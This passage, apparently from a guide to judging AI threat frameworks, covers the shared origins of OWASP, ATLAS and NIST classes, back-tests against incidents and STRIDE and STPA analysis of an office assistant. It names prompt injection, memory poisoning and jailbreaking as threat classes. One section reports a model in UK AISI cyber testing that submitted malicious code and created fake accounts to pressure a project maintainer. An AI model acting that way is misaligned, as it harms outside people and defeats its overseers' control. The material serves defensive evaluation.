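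MITRE created its ATLAS entry for this threat in September 2025, seven months after OWASP began publishing a broader list of threats to agents and three months before OWASP's Top 10 appeared, so either organisation could have borrowed from the other. NIST's March 2025 edition has no memory class in its index, and its section on the security of agents takes up less than a page. The sources therefore have one or two independent origins, depending on whether the ATLAS entry and OWASP's class go back to the same work.

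None of this makes memory poisoning unlikely. The team has its own reason to include the threat, because the office assistant reuses its notes. But the team should not treat the number of frameworks that list the threat as further evidence.

### Lines of descent between frameworks

Some people have worked on several of the frameworks a company might compare. OWASP's account of its review board, Sotiropoulos's slides, the AI Exchange's list of contributors and the author lists in NIST's taxonomy show the following overlaps.

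| Person | Roles |
|---|---|
| Apostol Vassilev, NIST | First-named author of NIST's 2023, 2025 and 2026 taxonomies; reviewer of OWASP's agentic list |
| Hyrum Anderson, Cisco | Co-author of NIST's 2023 and 2025 taxonomies; reviewer of OWASP's agentic list |
| John Sotiropoulos | Co-lead of OWASP's agentic list; founding co-lead of its LLM list; former AI Exchange liaison to other institutions; author of UK guidance now in a European standard |
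| Rock Lambros | Co-lead of OWASP's 2026 LLM list; core member of its agentic team; AI Exchange contributor |
| Rob van der Veer | Founder of the AI Exchange; co-editor of the draft security standard for the EU AI Act |

A reviewer who has spent years on one taxonomy is likely to notice when another list lacks one of its classes, so the two lists tend to become more alike. Reviewing a list is still not the same as writing it, and good reviewers also remove errors. The evaluator should trace people rather than employers, because affiliations change. NIST, for example, reissued its 2025 taxonomy with corrected affiliations after some corporate acquisitions.

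OWASP intends the AI Exchange to influence formal standards. Its charter describes the aim as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards", and the project plans to feed the Exchange into at least ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on threats to AI systems, and the EU AI Act. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, Van der Veer (2025) told OWASP's board that the project had contributed its framework to both the ISO/IEC standard and the EU security standard. OWASP had made him its official liaison to the European standards bodies. On its website, the AI Exchange goes further and claims that the guide "shaped" both documents.

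ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2025) is the draft international standard. CEN's *prEN 18282* is the draft European standard, which entered its formal comment stage in May 2026. The AI Exchange credits 83 contributors, 17 of them at least partly for reviewing the EU standard that summer. A company that finds the same threat in the AI Exchange and both standards should therefore start by assuming one origin. However, OWASP has an interest in appearing influential, and standards committees can reject or rewrite what they receive. These statements establish that material passed from the Exchange to the standards, but not how much of it the committees kept.

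Academic work also draws on earlier frameworks. STRIDE-AI's assessment tool takes its checklist from OWASP and ATLAS and produces reports aligned with ISO/IEC 27090. A company could use the tool to check its reading of the AI Exchange without realising that some of the threat classes in both may have the same origin.

NIST attributes its November 2026 draft to a literature review, conversations with experts, and research by its own specialists. It gave almost the same account of the 2025 edition, and the five people who wrote the draft had all worked on that edition too. NIST's own experiments would be new evidence, but other framework makers can read the same literature, and the experts may also advise OWASP. According to Sotiropoulos, OWASP also consulted NIST about its own agentic list. NIST's account is too general to show whether the sources for every class are independent, so an evaluator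 has to follow the references for each one.

Many frameworks also share test data. Huwyler, for instance, used one incident database both to rank threats and to test the classes containing them. If several publishers test their lists on that database, their good results are not independent either.

### Publishers' interests and rival tables

Sources that share an interest can agree without copying each other. If ten companies that sell monitoring tools for agents each decide that rogue agents are a leading threat, their common interest in selling those tools could explain the agreement. Interests also affect how publishers judge other frameworks, especially when they are introducing their own.

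Chang and colleagues compare Cisco's framework with ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy, OWASP's lists and a column for industry guidelines. They give Cisco "Yes" on all seven dimensions, while the other four together receive 3 "Yes", 17 "Partial" and 8 "No". Four of the seven dimensions, including coverage of content safety and of several media, closely follow design principles that Cisco had chosen for itself. Another is "unified integration", which is Cisco's stated purpose but not the purpose of a top-ten list.

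Some of the marks are also doubtful. Cisco gives ATLAS a "No" for agents and tools, but its description of that dimension includes persistent memory, and MITRE had added an entry for persistent memory three months earlier. "Partial" would have been fairer. Cisco gives itself a "Yes" on the same dimension while promising to publish a dedicated taxonomy of threats to agents later.

Academic authors need to show that they offer something new, even though they have no product to sell. In their comparison table, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz list a limitation for each of seven alternatives but put only a dash for their own framework. They fault OWASP's LLM list for covering only LLMs, but concede in their limitations section that their own framework is optimised for LLMs, doesn't yet cover attacks that use several media, and was tested on a single chatbot.

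Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, compare their framework with eight other approaches on eight dimensions, such as whether a computer can carry out the assessment rules. Their framework gets "Yes" on all five dimensions marked yes or no, and the other eight approaches get only one "Yes" in 40 cells, for ATLAS. They rate their framework's dependence on the assessor as low, although an assessor still scores each control from 0 to 3 and a person decides which controls correspond to which ATLAS safeguards. Written scoring rules probably reduce disagreement between assessors, but the rating needs testing with several of them.

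Huang and colleagues also take their attack techniques from a fixed edition of ATLAS. They state this openly, and it is a sensible choice for an assessment method. But it means their framework does not count as a separate origin for any threat, even though their table places it above ATLAS.

Each of the three tables rates its publisher's own framework best, on dimensions the publisher chose. An evaluator should ignore the publisher's own row and treat the criticisms of other frameworks as points to check. Some are correct, such as the point in both academic papers that ATLAS doesn't tell an organisation how to carry out an assessment. Anyone can confirm this by looking for the instructions. Chang and colleagues criticise ATLAS for relying on documented attacks, but this helps an evaluator trace the evidence.

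Statements that run against a publisher's interest deserve more weight. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that NIST's terminology and definitions are not meant to be exhaustive, and Chang and colleagues cite that admission among the shortcomings of existing frameworks. Microsoft says in *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, which relates OWASP's agentic list to a Microsoft product, that members of its red team helped review the list. OWASP's example for the first risk on the list is EchoLeak, a flaw in a Microsoft product, which makes it less plausible that the reviewers favoured threats that Microsoft's products address.

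### Convergence or copying

Framework makers can reply that their lists agree because the threats are real. Competent people who study the same systems should find many of the same weaknesses, and omitting prompt injection just to be original would serve readers badly. A publisher may also have checked an entry before copying it, in which case the copy is some additional evidence that the threat is real.

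Shared vocabulary is also useful, because two teams with different names for the white-letter email may not realise that they need the same defence. In April 2026 seven organisations, including OWASP, NIST and the SANS Institute, a security training body, formed MOSAIC, a group to coordinate their guidance. SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) describes practitioners who open ten documents and find ten definitions of "AI risk". The members plan to agree on basic terms, and the AI Exchange has contributed a taxonomy that links terms and controls across standards.

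However, agreement on names doesn't show where the evidence came from. The groups are more likely to have reached the same class independently if they cite different first cases, found by different people on different systems, and if they describe the same mechanism but draw the boundaries of the class differently. A dated draft from before the groups had any contact would be stronger evidence of independence. Copying is more likely if the lists share examples, unusual wording or mistakes, or if a class appears in one list soon after it was published in another.

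The best evidence comes from methods that could have produced different results. For its 2026 LLM list, OWASP compared practitioners' votes with incident data. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the data began with 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, though the vote remained the main basis for the ranking. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the vote and the incidents matched closely for sensitive information disclosure, which ranked second on the list. The voters may have had some of the same leaks in mind, but the match is still better evidence than a second committee's agreement.

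The two methods disagreed about prompt injection. Voters ranked it first, but incident counts alone would have left it outside the top ten. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop injections, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This may well be true, and the experiments show that the attack works. But under this explanation no incident count could challenge the ranking, because OWASP could take a high count as proof of the danger and a low one as proof of good defences. A fairer check would compare well-defended systems with poorly defended ones. If OWASP is right, successful injections should be much more common in the poorly defended systems.

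MOSAIC will make this tracing harder because its members will have agreed on terms before they publish. They could offset this by recording the date and kind of each shared entry's earliest evidence, and the organisation that first proposed the entry. Practitioners would then have one vocabulary, and evaluators could still count how many separate origins the entries have.

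## Testing a framework against later incidents and later editions

Attacks that came to light after a framework was published can't have shaped it, so they test it more fairly than the incidents its makers studied. In a back-test, the evaluator takes a fixed edition of the framework, collects later events and counts how many fit none of its classes. This is the closest available evidence of how completely a framework will cover future threats.

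The office assistant's team wants to launch soon and can't wait a year to see how the 2026.07 edition of ATLAS performs. It can test the edition that was current in July 2025 against events from the following twelve months. Some events probably won't fit, because MITRE didn't add its entry on false memories until September 2025. The result describes only the older edition, but if a publisher's previous edition had no class for a third of the next year's attacks, the team should expect the current one to miss many too.

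### The back-test step by step

1. Freeze the edition. Save its full text, including the definitions, and note the version and date.
2. Set the starting date. Include an event only if it first became public after the edition appeared.
3. Draw the sample. List incidents and published attacks within the scope, merge reports of the same event, and choose from the list at random.
4. Have two people code the events separately, using only the saved text. They can choose a class or answer "no class fits", "out of scope" or "too little detail".
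5. Calculate the residual rate and an interval around it.
6. Read the misfits together and look for features they share.

Coders need the saved text because the live website may contain a class that the publisher added in response to the incident they are coding. Coders who know the later class may also interpret an older class too broadly so that it covers the incident. A language model used as a coder can have the same problem if its training data included later editions.

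Merging reports of the same incident matters because the interval assumes the cases are independent. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents in March 2026. That is about four reports per incident on average, and famous incidents have far more, so a random sample of reports could count the same incident several times.

Reviewers should record "out of scope" separately from "no class fits", or incidents that the framework fails to classify can drop out of the count. The Agent Incident Registry, for example, has 487 records, and all 451 that it treats as within the scope of OWASP's agentic list have a code. Reviewers may have excluded some of the other 36 because no code fitted. If they excluded all 36 for that reason, the share of records that the list fails to classify would be about 7 per cent rather than zero.

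Suppose the team samples 70 events. The figures are illustrative. Ten have too little detail to code, and nine of the other 60 fit no class, so the residual rate is 15 per cent. A standard way to put an interval around such a rate is the Wilson formula, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence:

**interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

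The interval runs from 8 to 26 per cent. The company's acceptance statement allows up to 20 per cent of events to have no class, so the framework passes as the statement is worded, but the true rate could still be above the limit. At the same observed rate, the team would need about 250 codable events to bring the top of the interval below 20 per cent. The ten events with little detail add further doubt, because the rate across all 70 would be 13 per cent if none of them were misfits and 27 per cent if all of them were.

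The misfits are often more useful than the rate. If five of the nine involve false entries in an assistant's notes, the framework lacks one class, which the team can add. The residual rate on this sample then falls to 4 in 60, or 7 per cent, but the team would need fresh events to test the new class because it wrote the class to fit those five. If the nine have nothing in common, no single addition will help much, and the team has more reason to look for threats without the framework.

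The dates of the misfits are also worth checking. Two in the first six months and seven in the last six could mean the edition is going out of date, although with so few cases the difference could easily be chance.

### What a clean result allows

A back-test may find no misfits at all. If the true misfit rate is r and the cases are independent, the chance of finding none in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for r gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

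**upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n**

Huwyler found a class for every one of 133 incidents, but under a statistical approximation called the rule of three, the true misfit rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent. An evaluator would need 300 incidents without a misfit to lower that limit to 1 per cent.

The 2.3 per cent limit applies only to the kind of case in the sample. Huwyler's incidents came from one public database, and most were misuse or unreliable outputs, so the limit doesn't cover attacks that victims kept quiet. It also doesn't hold for small groups within the sample. If ten of the 133 incidents involved agents, for instance, the true misfit rate for agents could be as high as 26 per cent even if all ten fitted the framework. And since almost any incident can fit into a very broad class, a clean result is weak evidence until the framework has passed the checks on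 the level of detail.

### Fifty-two attacks coded against OWASP's list

In *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026) coded 52 case studies from MITRE ATLAS against the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. They used directed content analysis, in which coders look for each of a set of existing categories in the text. They found substantial but uneven alignment, and three kinds of gap.

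Some OWASP categories rarely appear in the ATLAS cases. This concerns the soundness of the OWASP list rather than its completeness, and the fault is probably in the collection of cases.

OWASP's list is also a poor fit for vulnerabilities specific to a modality, meaning a type of data such as images or sound. Part of this gap arises because ATLAS covers machine learning in general, while OWASP's list covers applications built on language models. The gap matters for the many assistants that now read images, though a company whose assistant reads only text could reasonably ignore it. OWASP seems to agree that it matters, since Invicti reports that the 2026 edition widened prompt injection to include attacks that cross from one modality to another.

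The remaining gap in OWASP's list is the steps attackers take to prepare. ATLAS includes them because it follows an attack from the attacker's side, while OWASP lists risks in the application. The omission matters little for the office assistant's design review, since the team can't control an outsider's research. Staff who monitor for attacks have more need of those steps, because preparation can provide an early warning.

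This isn't a strict back-test, because MITRE began ATLAS in 2020, about three years before OWASP's first list, and OWASP's contributors could have known some of the cases when they wrote it. The sample is also small. Even if all 52 cases had fitted, the true misfit rate could still be nearly 6 per cent by the rule of three. The study is still useful because it describes what didn't fit, which gives a reader three specific places to look.

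### Responses that 13 documents left out

Researchers can run the same kind of test on a list of safeguards. In a March 2026 paper, since revised, Popchanovska and colleagues tested MIT's AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy. MIT's team had built the taxonomy from 831 measures in 13 existing documents, without using incidents. Popchanovska and colleagues took 9,705 incident entries from three repositories and used one news article per entry to find out what companies, courts and others had done after the incident.

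A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the responses from the articles and grouped them into draft categories. The researchers compared the draft categories by hand with MIT's taxonomy and added nine subcategories to its 23. The model then labelled 6,893 records using all 32.

| Repository | Labels | Share in the nine added subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 4,218 | 36.9% |
| AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents and controversies | 4,500 | 37.1% |
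| AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | 15,276 | 41.9% |

MIT's taxonomy had no place for some real responses, but their share was smaller than two-fifths. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that four of the nine additions are finer divisions of controls the taxonomy already contained. One of these is incident investigation, the most common addition. Another is switching off a feature after an incident, which overlaps with the emergency shutdowns that MIT's taxonomy lists under incident response. Without these four, the added share is at most about 16, 20 and 23 per cent in the three repositories, calculated from their published counts.

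Much of what remains isn't a safeguard. Actions by courts, police and regulators make up about a third of all the labels in the added subcategories. A lawsuit may well change a company's behaviour, but it isn't a control the company can adopt. Denials also have their own subcategory, with only about 1 per cent of all labels. MIT's taxonomy defines a mitigation as something that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk, so it excludes denials by design. Counting them as omissions would penalise the taxonomy for leaving out something beyond its scope.

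Coding the records with only the original 23 subcategories and counting those that fitted none would measure the gap more directly. With all 32, only 67 of the 6,893 records, or 1 per cent, received no label except "Other", but a low figure was to be expected because the added subcategories came from the same records. The researchers also found the 32 subcategories sufficient for 50 articles that they hadn't used to build the taxonomy. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a misfit rate of up to 6 per cent. The test is also weaker than it looks because the researchers chose the articles by keyword and several of the incidents were also in the repositories.

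Checks against human coders partly support the use of a language model to label the records. Two people separately labelled 300 records, with a kappa of 0.76 between them and of 0.84 and 0.88 between each of them and the model. However, they labelled the model's list of extracted responses rather than the original articles, so the comparison can't reveal errors in extraction. A second language model checked the extraction by comparing 375 statements with their articles, and judged 87 per cent of them faithful. Both the people and GPT-5-mini worked from the subcategories' names without their definitions, so their agreement shows that the names are fairly clear but doesn't show that the labels follow the definitions.

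### An AI model that attacked a software project

A single case can sometimes reveal more about a framework than a rate can. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked a real software project. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic's account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), says the model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

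For the maintainer, this was a familiar kind of attack. MITRE's ATT&CK has long included techniques for tampering with software that others rely on and for creating accounts to use in an attack, and these apply in much the same way whether or not the attacker is a person. The agent's operator has a different problem, because their own system started the attack. They need a threat class that covers this possibility.

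NIST's 2025 taxonomy doesn't cover this case, in which the agent was the attacker. Its index has an entry called "Misaligned Outputs", but in a list of attacks on AI systems. Vassilev and colleagues state that flaws causing failures "outside the context of adversarial use" are out of scope. NIST describes the November 2026 draft as also concerning attacks on agents. A coder should record the case as out of scope for the 2025 edition, and a company that needs to cover such behaviour should look for another framework.

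Excessive agency, on OWASP's LLM list, fits part of the case. Infosecurity Magazine describes it as a weakness that allows damaging actions after unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs, mainly because a system has too many functions, permissions or freedoms. An engineer who read that definition would think of restricting the agent's internet access, which would help, but the definition doesn't mention deceiving or pressuring people. Judging by its name, the closest match is the Rogue Agents class on OWASP's agentic list. That list appeared in December 2025, so the incident is a genuine back-test case for it. Before recording a full match, coders should check whether they read the class as including an agent that no outsider has compromised.

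Requiring coders to pick one of Huwyler's nine classes can hide a poor fit. Nobody used the model to attack the project, so the incident doesn't fit well under misuse, and the malicious code wasn't the kind of false result that belongs under unreliable outputs. A coder without the option "no class fits" would probably choose misuse, which would group the incident with the deepfakes and scams already in that class.

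The institute had removed safeguards that an ordinary company would keep, which is a good reason to consider the event unlikely in an office. The case still counts, because a threat list should include events that are unlikely but serious. The institute's later replays suggest that the behaviour wasn't a simple misunderstanding. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

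The team should include the case because the office assistant can propose code and its scope includes harm that the assistant itself starts. Excessive agency is an adequate class for the team's design review because it leads to a useful change. It would be a poor class for counting incidents, since it would group the event with ordinary permission mistakes and leave out the most unusual fact about it.

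### What incident databases miss

The institute published an account of its own test. Few organisations have any reason to do the same. Many back-tests also depend on databases that contain only what someone chose to report.

News coverage determines much of what those databases contain. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) compared 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database with academic research and with AI companies' policies on reporting vulnerabilities. Most of the incidents concerned content safety, such as harmful or abusive output, while the researchers and companies concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. A back-test based only on incidents would therefore mainly test a framework's classes for bad output, and one based only on research papers would mainly test its technical classes. An evaluator should sample both and report a residual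 rate for each, because a combined rate would depend on how many incidents and papers were sampled.

The same selection affects how common each threat looks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that misinformation, unlike prompt injection, ranks among the top LLM threats by number of incidents. Anyone can photograph a chatbot's false answer, but the victim of the white-letter email may never find out about the attack. Popchanovska and colleagues warn that lawsuits and fines attract reporters while internal repairs stay private, which probably inflates the share of legal responses in their results.

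Krawczyk and colleagues point out that many attacks go unreported. They found only ten reports on the website of AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities: five from 2022, three from 2023 and two from 2025. Companies' own policies may also discourage reporting. Piao and colleagues examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36 per cent had no established policy for receiving reports of vulnerabilities and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks. Of the policies that address AI, 71 per cent cover prompt injection, but only 27 per cent cover jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Researchers have little reason to report jailbreaks to a vendor whose policy doesn't cover them, so a database built from vendors' notices would contain few of them.

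Even a reported incident may lack the detail needed to classify it. OWASP gathered 7,714 incident records for its 2026 list, and according to ReversingLabs, 6,639 had enough detail to classify, which leaves out 14 per cent. Missing detail usually makes a framework's coverage look better, because a report that an assistant "leaked data" easily fits a broad class, while a full account of how the leak happened might not fit any class.

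These biases work in different directions. Legal responses are over-represented, which made MIT's taxonomy look less complete than it probably is, but hidden attacks and vague reports make threat lists look more complete than they are. An evaluator can't correct for these biases with a formula, because nobody knows how many attacks are missing. Private cases help a little, so the office assistant's team could ask its security supplier for anonymised, unpublished incidents and code them as a separate group.

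### What new editions add

A second test compares a framework with its later editions and doesn't require a sample of incidents. If a new edition adds a class for a threat that was already within the framework's scope, the old edition had a gap. But some changes don't reveal a gap, so the evaluator has to compare definitions as well as titles. OWASP's LLM lists of 2023, 2025 and 2026 contain both kinds of change.

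| Change | Example | What it implies about the older edition |
|---|---|---|
| New class | Vector and embedding weaknesses, in 2025 | It had no specific class for this threat |
| Wider definition | Prompt injection extended to persistence in memory, in 2026 | Its class described some cases poorly |
| New name and wider scope | System prompt leakage became hidden context exposure, in 2026 | Its class was too narrow |
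| Threat moved | Model theft lost its own entry in 2025 and now belongs under unbounded consumption | Probably no gap |
| New rank | Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, in 2026 | No gap |

Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes most of the changes to the list's classes. Two of the ten classes in the 2025 edition were new: system prompt leakage (the exposure of a system's hidden instructions) and weaknesses in the databases that assistants search for relevant documents. The edition dropped model theft and no longer listed insecure plugin design separately. The additions suggest that the 2023 list had gaps only two years into the spread of chatbots.

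The 2026 edition kept all ten classes, reordered eight and renamed one. Comparing only the titles would reveal no gaps in the 2025 list, but the new definitions cover threats that it missed. Hidden context exposure, whose old title referred only to the system prompt, now covers any material that the system keeps from the user but an attacker can read back. For the office assistant, that includes the contracts it has retrieved. Invicti reports that data and model poisoning now includes the subversion of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. Widening a class closes a gap without lengthening the list, but each wider class needs a new split test.

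The LLM list may also have stayed stable because OWASP put new threats in a separate list for agents. OWASP published that list in December 2025, between the two LLM editions. A company that compared only the LLM editions would see ten unchanged classes and could miss the agent list.

OWASP used incidents in preparing the 2026 edition, but mainly to test its ranking. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* reports that the practitioners' vote still carried about 75 per cent of the weight in that ranking. An incident that fits none of the candidate classes can't change how any of them ranks. Someone looking for missing classes should first read the incidents that Lambros and Wilson's human reviewers judged out of scope.

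NIST's taxonomy has changed more visibly. Its first edition, dated 2023 but released in January 2024, already had separate sections on direct and indirect prompt injection. The programmer and writer Simon Willison (2024) noted this at the time, but objected that the section on direct injection wrongly included jailbreaking. The 2025 edition calls the corresponding section "Direct Prompting Attacks", a broader name that fits both direct injection and jailbreaking. This change made the category more accurate without adding a new threat to the taxonomy.

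NIST's summary of the 2025 revisions mentions an updated and restructured section on generative AI and a new index of attacks. Cisco, which employed two of the co-authors, describes supply chain attacks on generative AI as "an entirely new arsenal". Because "new" in an announcement can mean new to the document or new to the technology, an evaluator should check the older edition's text before concluding that it missed a threat.

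The 2025 index has 13 distinct entries for generative AI attacks, listed a total of 20 times under five headings, and none of them mentions agents. An attack through an agent's tools could go under "Compromising connected resources", but that category is broad enough to cover many different attacks. The 2026 draft concentrates on agents and, as NIST announced, has a separate index for attacks on them. This change is the clearest sign of a gap in the three editions, and a reader could have guessed at the gap from the 2025 edition's very short section on agents. The size of the gap is harder to measure. The old edition was too coarse if the new index mostly divides up "Compromising connected resources" and indirect injection, and it was incomplete if the new index contains mechanisms that no old entry describes. The evaluator can find out by trying to place each new entry in the 2025 index,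 with "no class fits" as an option.

Comparing editions reveals only the gaps that the publisher noticed and chose to fix, so a list that is never revised will appear to have no gaps.

### How long a threat waits for a class

The dates of additions also show how long a framework's users went without each threat class. The evaluator counts the months from the earliest public demonstration of a threat until each framework included it. This table gives the results for three threats to the office assistant.

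| Threat | Early public demonstration | Inclusion | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023, by Greshake and colleagues | OWASP's LLM list, August 2023 | 6 |
| | | ATLAS, October 2023 | 8 |
| | | NIST, January 2024 | 11 |
| Exposure of hidden instructions | February 2023, on Microsoft's Bing chatbot | OWASP's LLM list as a separate class, November 2024 | 21 |
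| False memories | May 2024, by Johann Rehberger, on ChatGPT | OWASP's broader list of threats to agents, February 2025 | 9 |
| | | ATLAS, September 2025 | 16 |
| | | OWASP's agentic top ten, December 2025 | 19 |

The lags range from half a year to almost two years. They are minimums, because somebody may have demonstrated a threat earlier without attracting attention. An average calculated from such a table would also understate how long publishers take to add threats, because it would leave out the slowest cases, which no framework has yet included.

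Part of the delay comes from the publishing schedule. OWASP released the LLM editions dated 2025 and 2026 about 21 months apart. Even if the committee accepted a threat at once, one demonstrated at a random time in that period would not be published until the next edition, more than ten months later on average. ATLAS now has monthly releases, so its schedule adds only a couple of weeks. Any longer delay comes from noticing the threat and deciding that the evidence is good enough.

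A short lag isn't always better. A publisher that accepted every new demonstration would soon have a long list of attacks that worked once on one product. For a design review, a shorter list is worth waiting a few months to see whether an attack works on a second product. The wait usually isn't worthwhile for a red team, which can try the attack with little effort.

The company plans to run the office assistant for three years. If the typical lag is 16 months, as it was for false memories in ATLAS, even a promptly updated threat list will always lack the threats that researchers first demonstrated in the past 16 months. If the company never updates the list after launch, by the end of the third year the list could lack threats that have been public for up to 52 months. Someone on the team should therefore read new attack research every month and keep a short list of threats that the framework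 doesn't have yet.

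## Deriving threats from the system without the framework

Back-tests and comparisons of editions only reveal threats that are already public. The way this company has connected the office assistant's parts may also create weaknesses that no outside list will describe. One acceptance statement therefore requires the framework to have a class for every serious threat that the team derives from its own system.

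The team has to write this second list before it opens the framework, for the same reason that it fixed its criteria first. If the framework's headings influenced the list, coverage would look high only because both lists came from the framework. The team can't correct this later because it will already have read the headings.

Most security engineers have already seen OWASP's lists, so a completely independent threat list is unrealistic. It helps to include people who don't know those lists but who built the assistant or will use it every day. Beside each threat, the team should also write which part or connection of the system suggested it, because a threat recalled from a published list often can't be traced to one. The team then dates its own list and stops editing it.

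### STRIDE applied to a data-flow diagram

STRIDE is Microsoft's method for finding security threats in a software design, named after the initials of six types of threat. The definitions below follow *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015). The examples are invented.

| Type | Meaning | Example for the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A person or program poses as a legitimate one | An outsider's email appears to come from the employee's manager |
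| Tampering | An attacker changes data or software without permission | A customer's document leads the model to write a false entry in its notes |
| Repudiation | A user can deny having done something | A programmer denies approving a code change, and no log can settle the matter |
| Information disclosure | Somebody obtains private information they shouldn't see | The white-letter email sends contract prices to an outsider |
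| Denial of service | An attacker makes a resource unavailable to its users | Thousands of long emails use up the daily budget for model calls |
| Elevation of privilege | Somebody gains access that the system should deny them | An employee gets the assistant to open a file closed to her |

The analyst first draws a data-flow diagram, which shows how information moves through the system. The diagram contains external entities (people and systems outside the software), processes (running software), data stores and data flows. The analyst also writes down assumptions, such as "all connections are encrypted", because they can rule out some threats.

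The types of threat to consider depend on the kind of element. The analyst considers spoofing and repudiation for an external entity, all six types for a process, and tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for a data store or a data flow. Each pairing of element and threat type has a checklist of more specific threats, and the analyst records the ones that apply.

Suppose the team's diagram has three external entities (employees, programmers and outsiders), three processes (the chat window, the controlling program and the model), four data stores and 20 data flows. That makes 3 × 2 + 3 × 6 + 4 × 3 + 20 × 3 = 96 pairings to consider. One of them is information disclosure from the notes. The company has restricted who can open contracts, but the model's notes contain summaries of them. The developers put the notes in a folder that the whole department can read, including people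 who aren't allowed to open the contracts.

### Unsafe actions and missing feedback

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method that originated at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It suits accidents in which every part works as designed. As *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains, the analyst models the system as a hierarchy of controllers. Each controller sends control actions to the process below it and receives feedback about the state of that process.

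1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss in bad enough conditions.
2. Draw the controllers, their control actions and the feedback they receive.
3. For each control action, work out how it could be unsafe.
4. Write loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could come about.

For the third step, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist to identify whether an action could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of order, or stopped too late or too early.

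One loss for the office assistant is that a customer receives confidential information. The assistant sending text the employee hasn't approved is a hazard that could lead to this loss. Her approval of each draft is the control action that should prevent it. Applying "incorrect" to that action gives a case the team already knows, in which she approves an email with the wrong customer's prices. Applying "prolonged" gives a new case, in which she approves a draft in the evening and the controlling program holds it until the customer's office opens. Overnight a new message arrives, and the model updates the draft with figures from another file. Her approval is still attached to the email, so the program sends the new version in the morning.

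The model was supposed to keep drafts up to date, the program was supposed to send approved emails, and the employee did read what she approved. But she got no feedback that the text had changed. The remedy is a rule that any change to a draft cancels its approval.

STPA can produce even more paperwork than STRIDE. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calculates that a small system with 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. A team with limited time should begin with the actions that could cause the worst losses.

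A STRIDE analyst would probably miss the changed draft, because the six threat types focus on people who misuse a system, and nobody misused this one. The analyst might find a hostile version in which an outsider sends the second message on purpose, but the harm can happen without one. An STPA analyst would probably miss the colleague who reads the notes, because reading a file is neither a control action nor feedback to a controller, and the assistant behaves the same whether or not she reads it. Skilled analysts can extend either method to cover the case it would miss, for instance by treating "grant access to the notes" as a control action, but a team that uses both methods depends less on that skill.

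### Comparing the derived list with a published one

The team opens the framework only after it has derived its own threats. It then looks for a class that matches each threat and records how strong the match is. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, similarly lists each threat with its STRIDE types and adds an OWASP category "whenever available", so threats without a category are easy to see. The review also scores severity separately for each scenario. One threat scored higher when the attacker no longer needed high privileges, which is a reason for the team to take severity from its own analysis rather than from a published ranking.

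Suppose the published list is OWASP's 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications. The readable notes fit under the broad class of sensitive information disclosure, and partly under hidden context exposure. The changed draft fits best under excessive agency, but only partly. An engineer who read that class would think of removing permissions or adding an approval step, but this system fails at the approval step it already has. The threat is serious by the company's definition because the assistant sends an email without informed consent. If OWASP's list were the only one used in the design review, it would therefore fail the acceptance statement unless the team accepted a partial match.

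The team should also check its derived list against the framework. If the framework includes a relevant class of threat that the list lacks, such as unbounded consumption of computing resources, the team's analysis was incomplete. The team should add the threat to its plans but leave the dated list unchanged, because the omission is evidence of how much the team overlooks.

### How much one analysis misses

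Experiments suggest that a single analysis often misses more than half of the threats it could have found. Scandariato and colleagues had 57 master's students apply STRIDE to a digital newspaper system over three years of a course. In the first two years, the average team found 21 correct threats, overlooked 39 and reported 5 that were wrong. Precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, averaged 0.81, and recall, the share of existing threats that the team found, averaged 0.36. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with more security built in, and their precision and recall were slightly lower, at 0.76 and 0.31.

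Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 of 55 applicable threats, while another found 8 of 60. Teams that spent more time didn't find more, and no particular threat was commonly missed. The researchers had the impression that the number of possible threats overwhelmed the students, who didn't realise how many they had missed.

These were students, and experienced analysts may do better. But the researchers counted a threat as overlooked only if it appeared in STRIDE's own catalogue, so missing something like the changed draft would not have lowered a team's recall.

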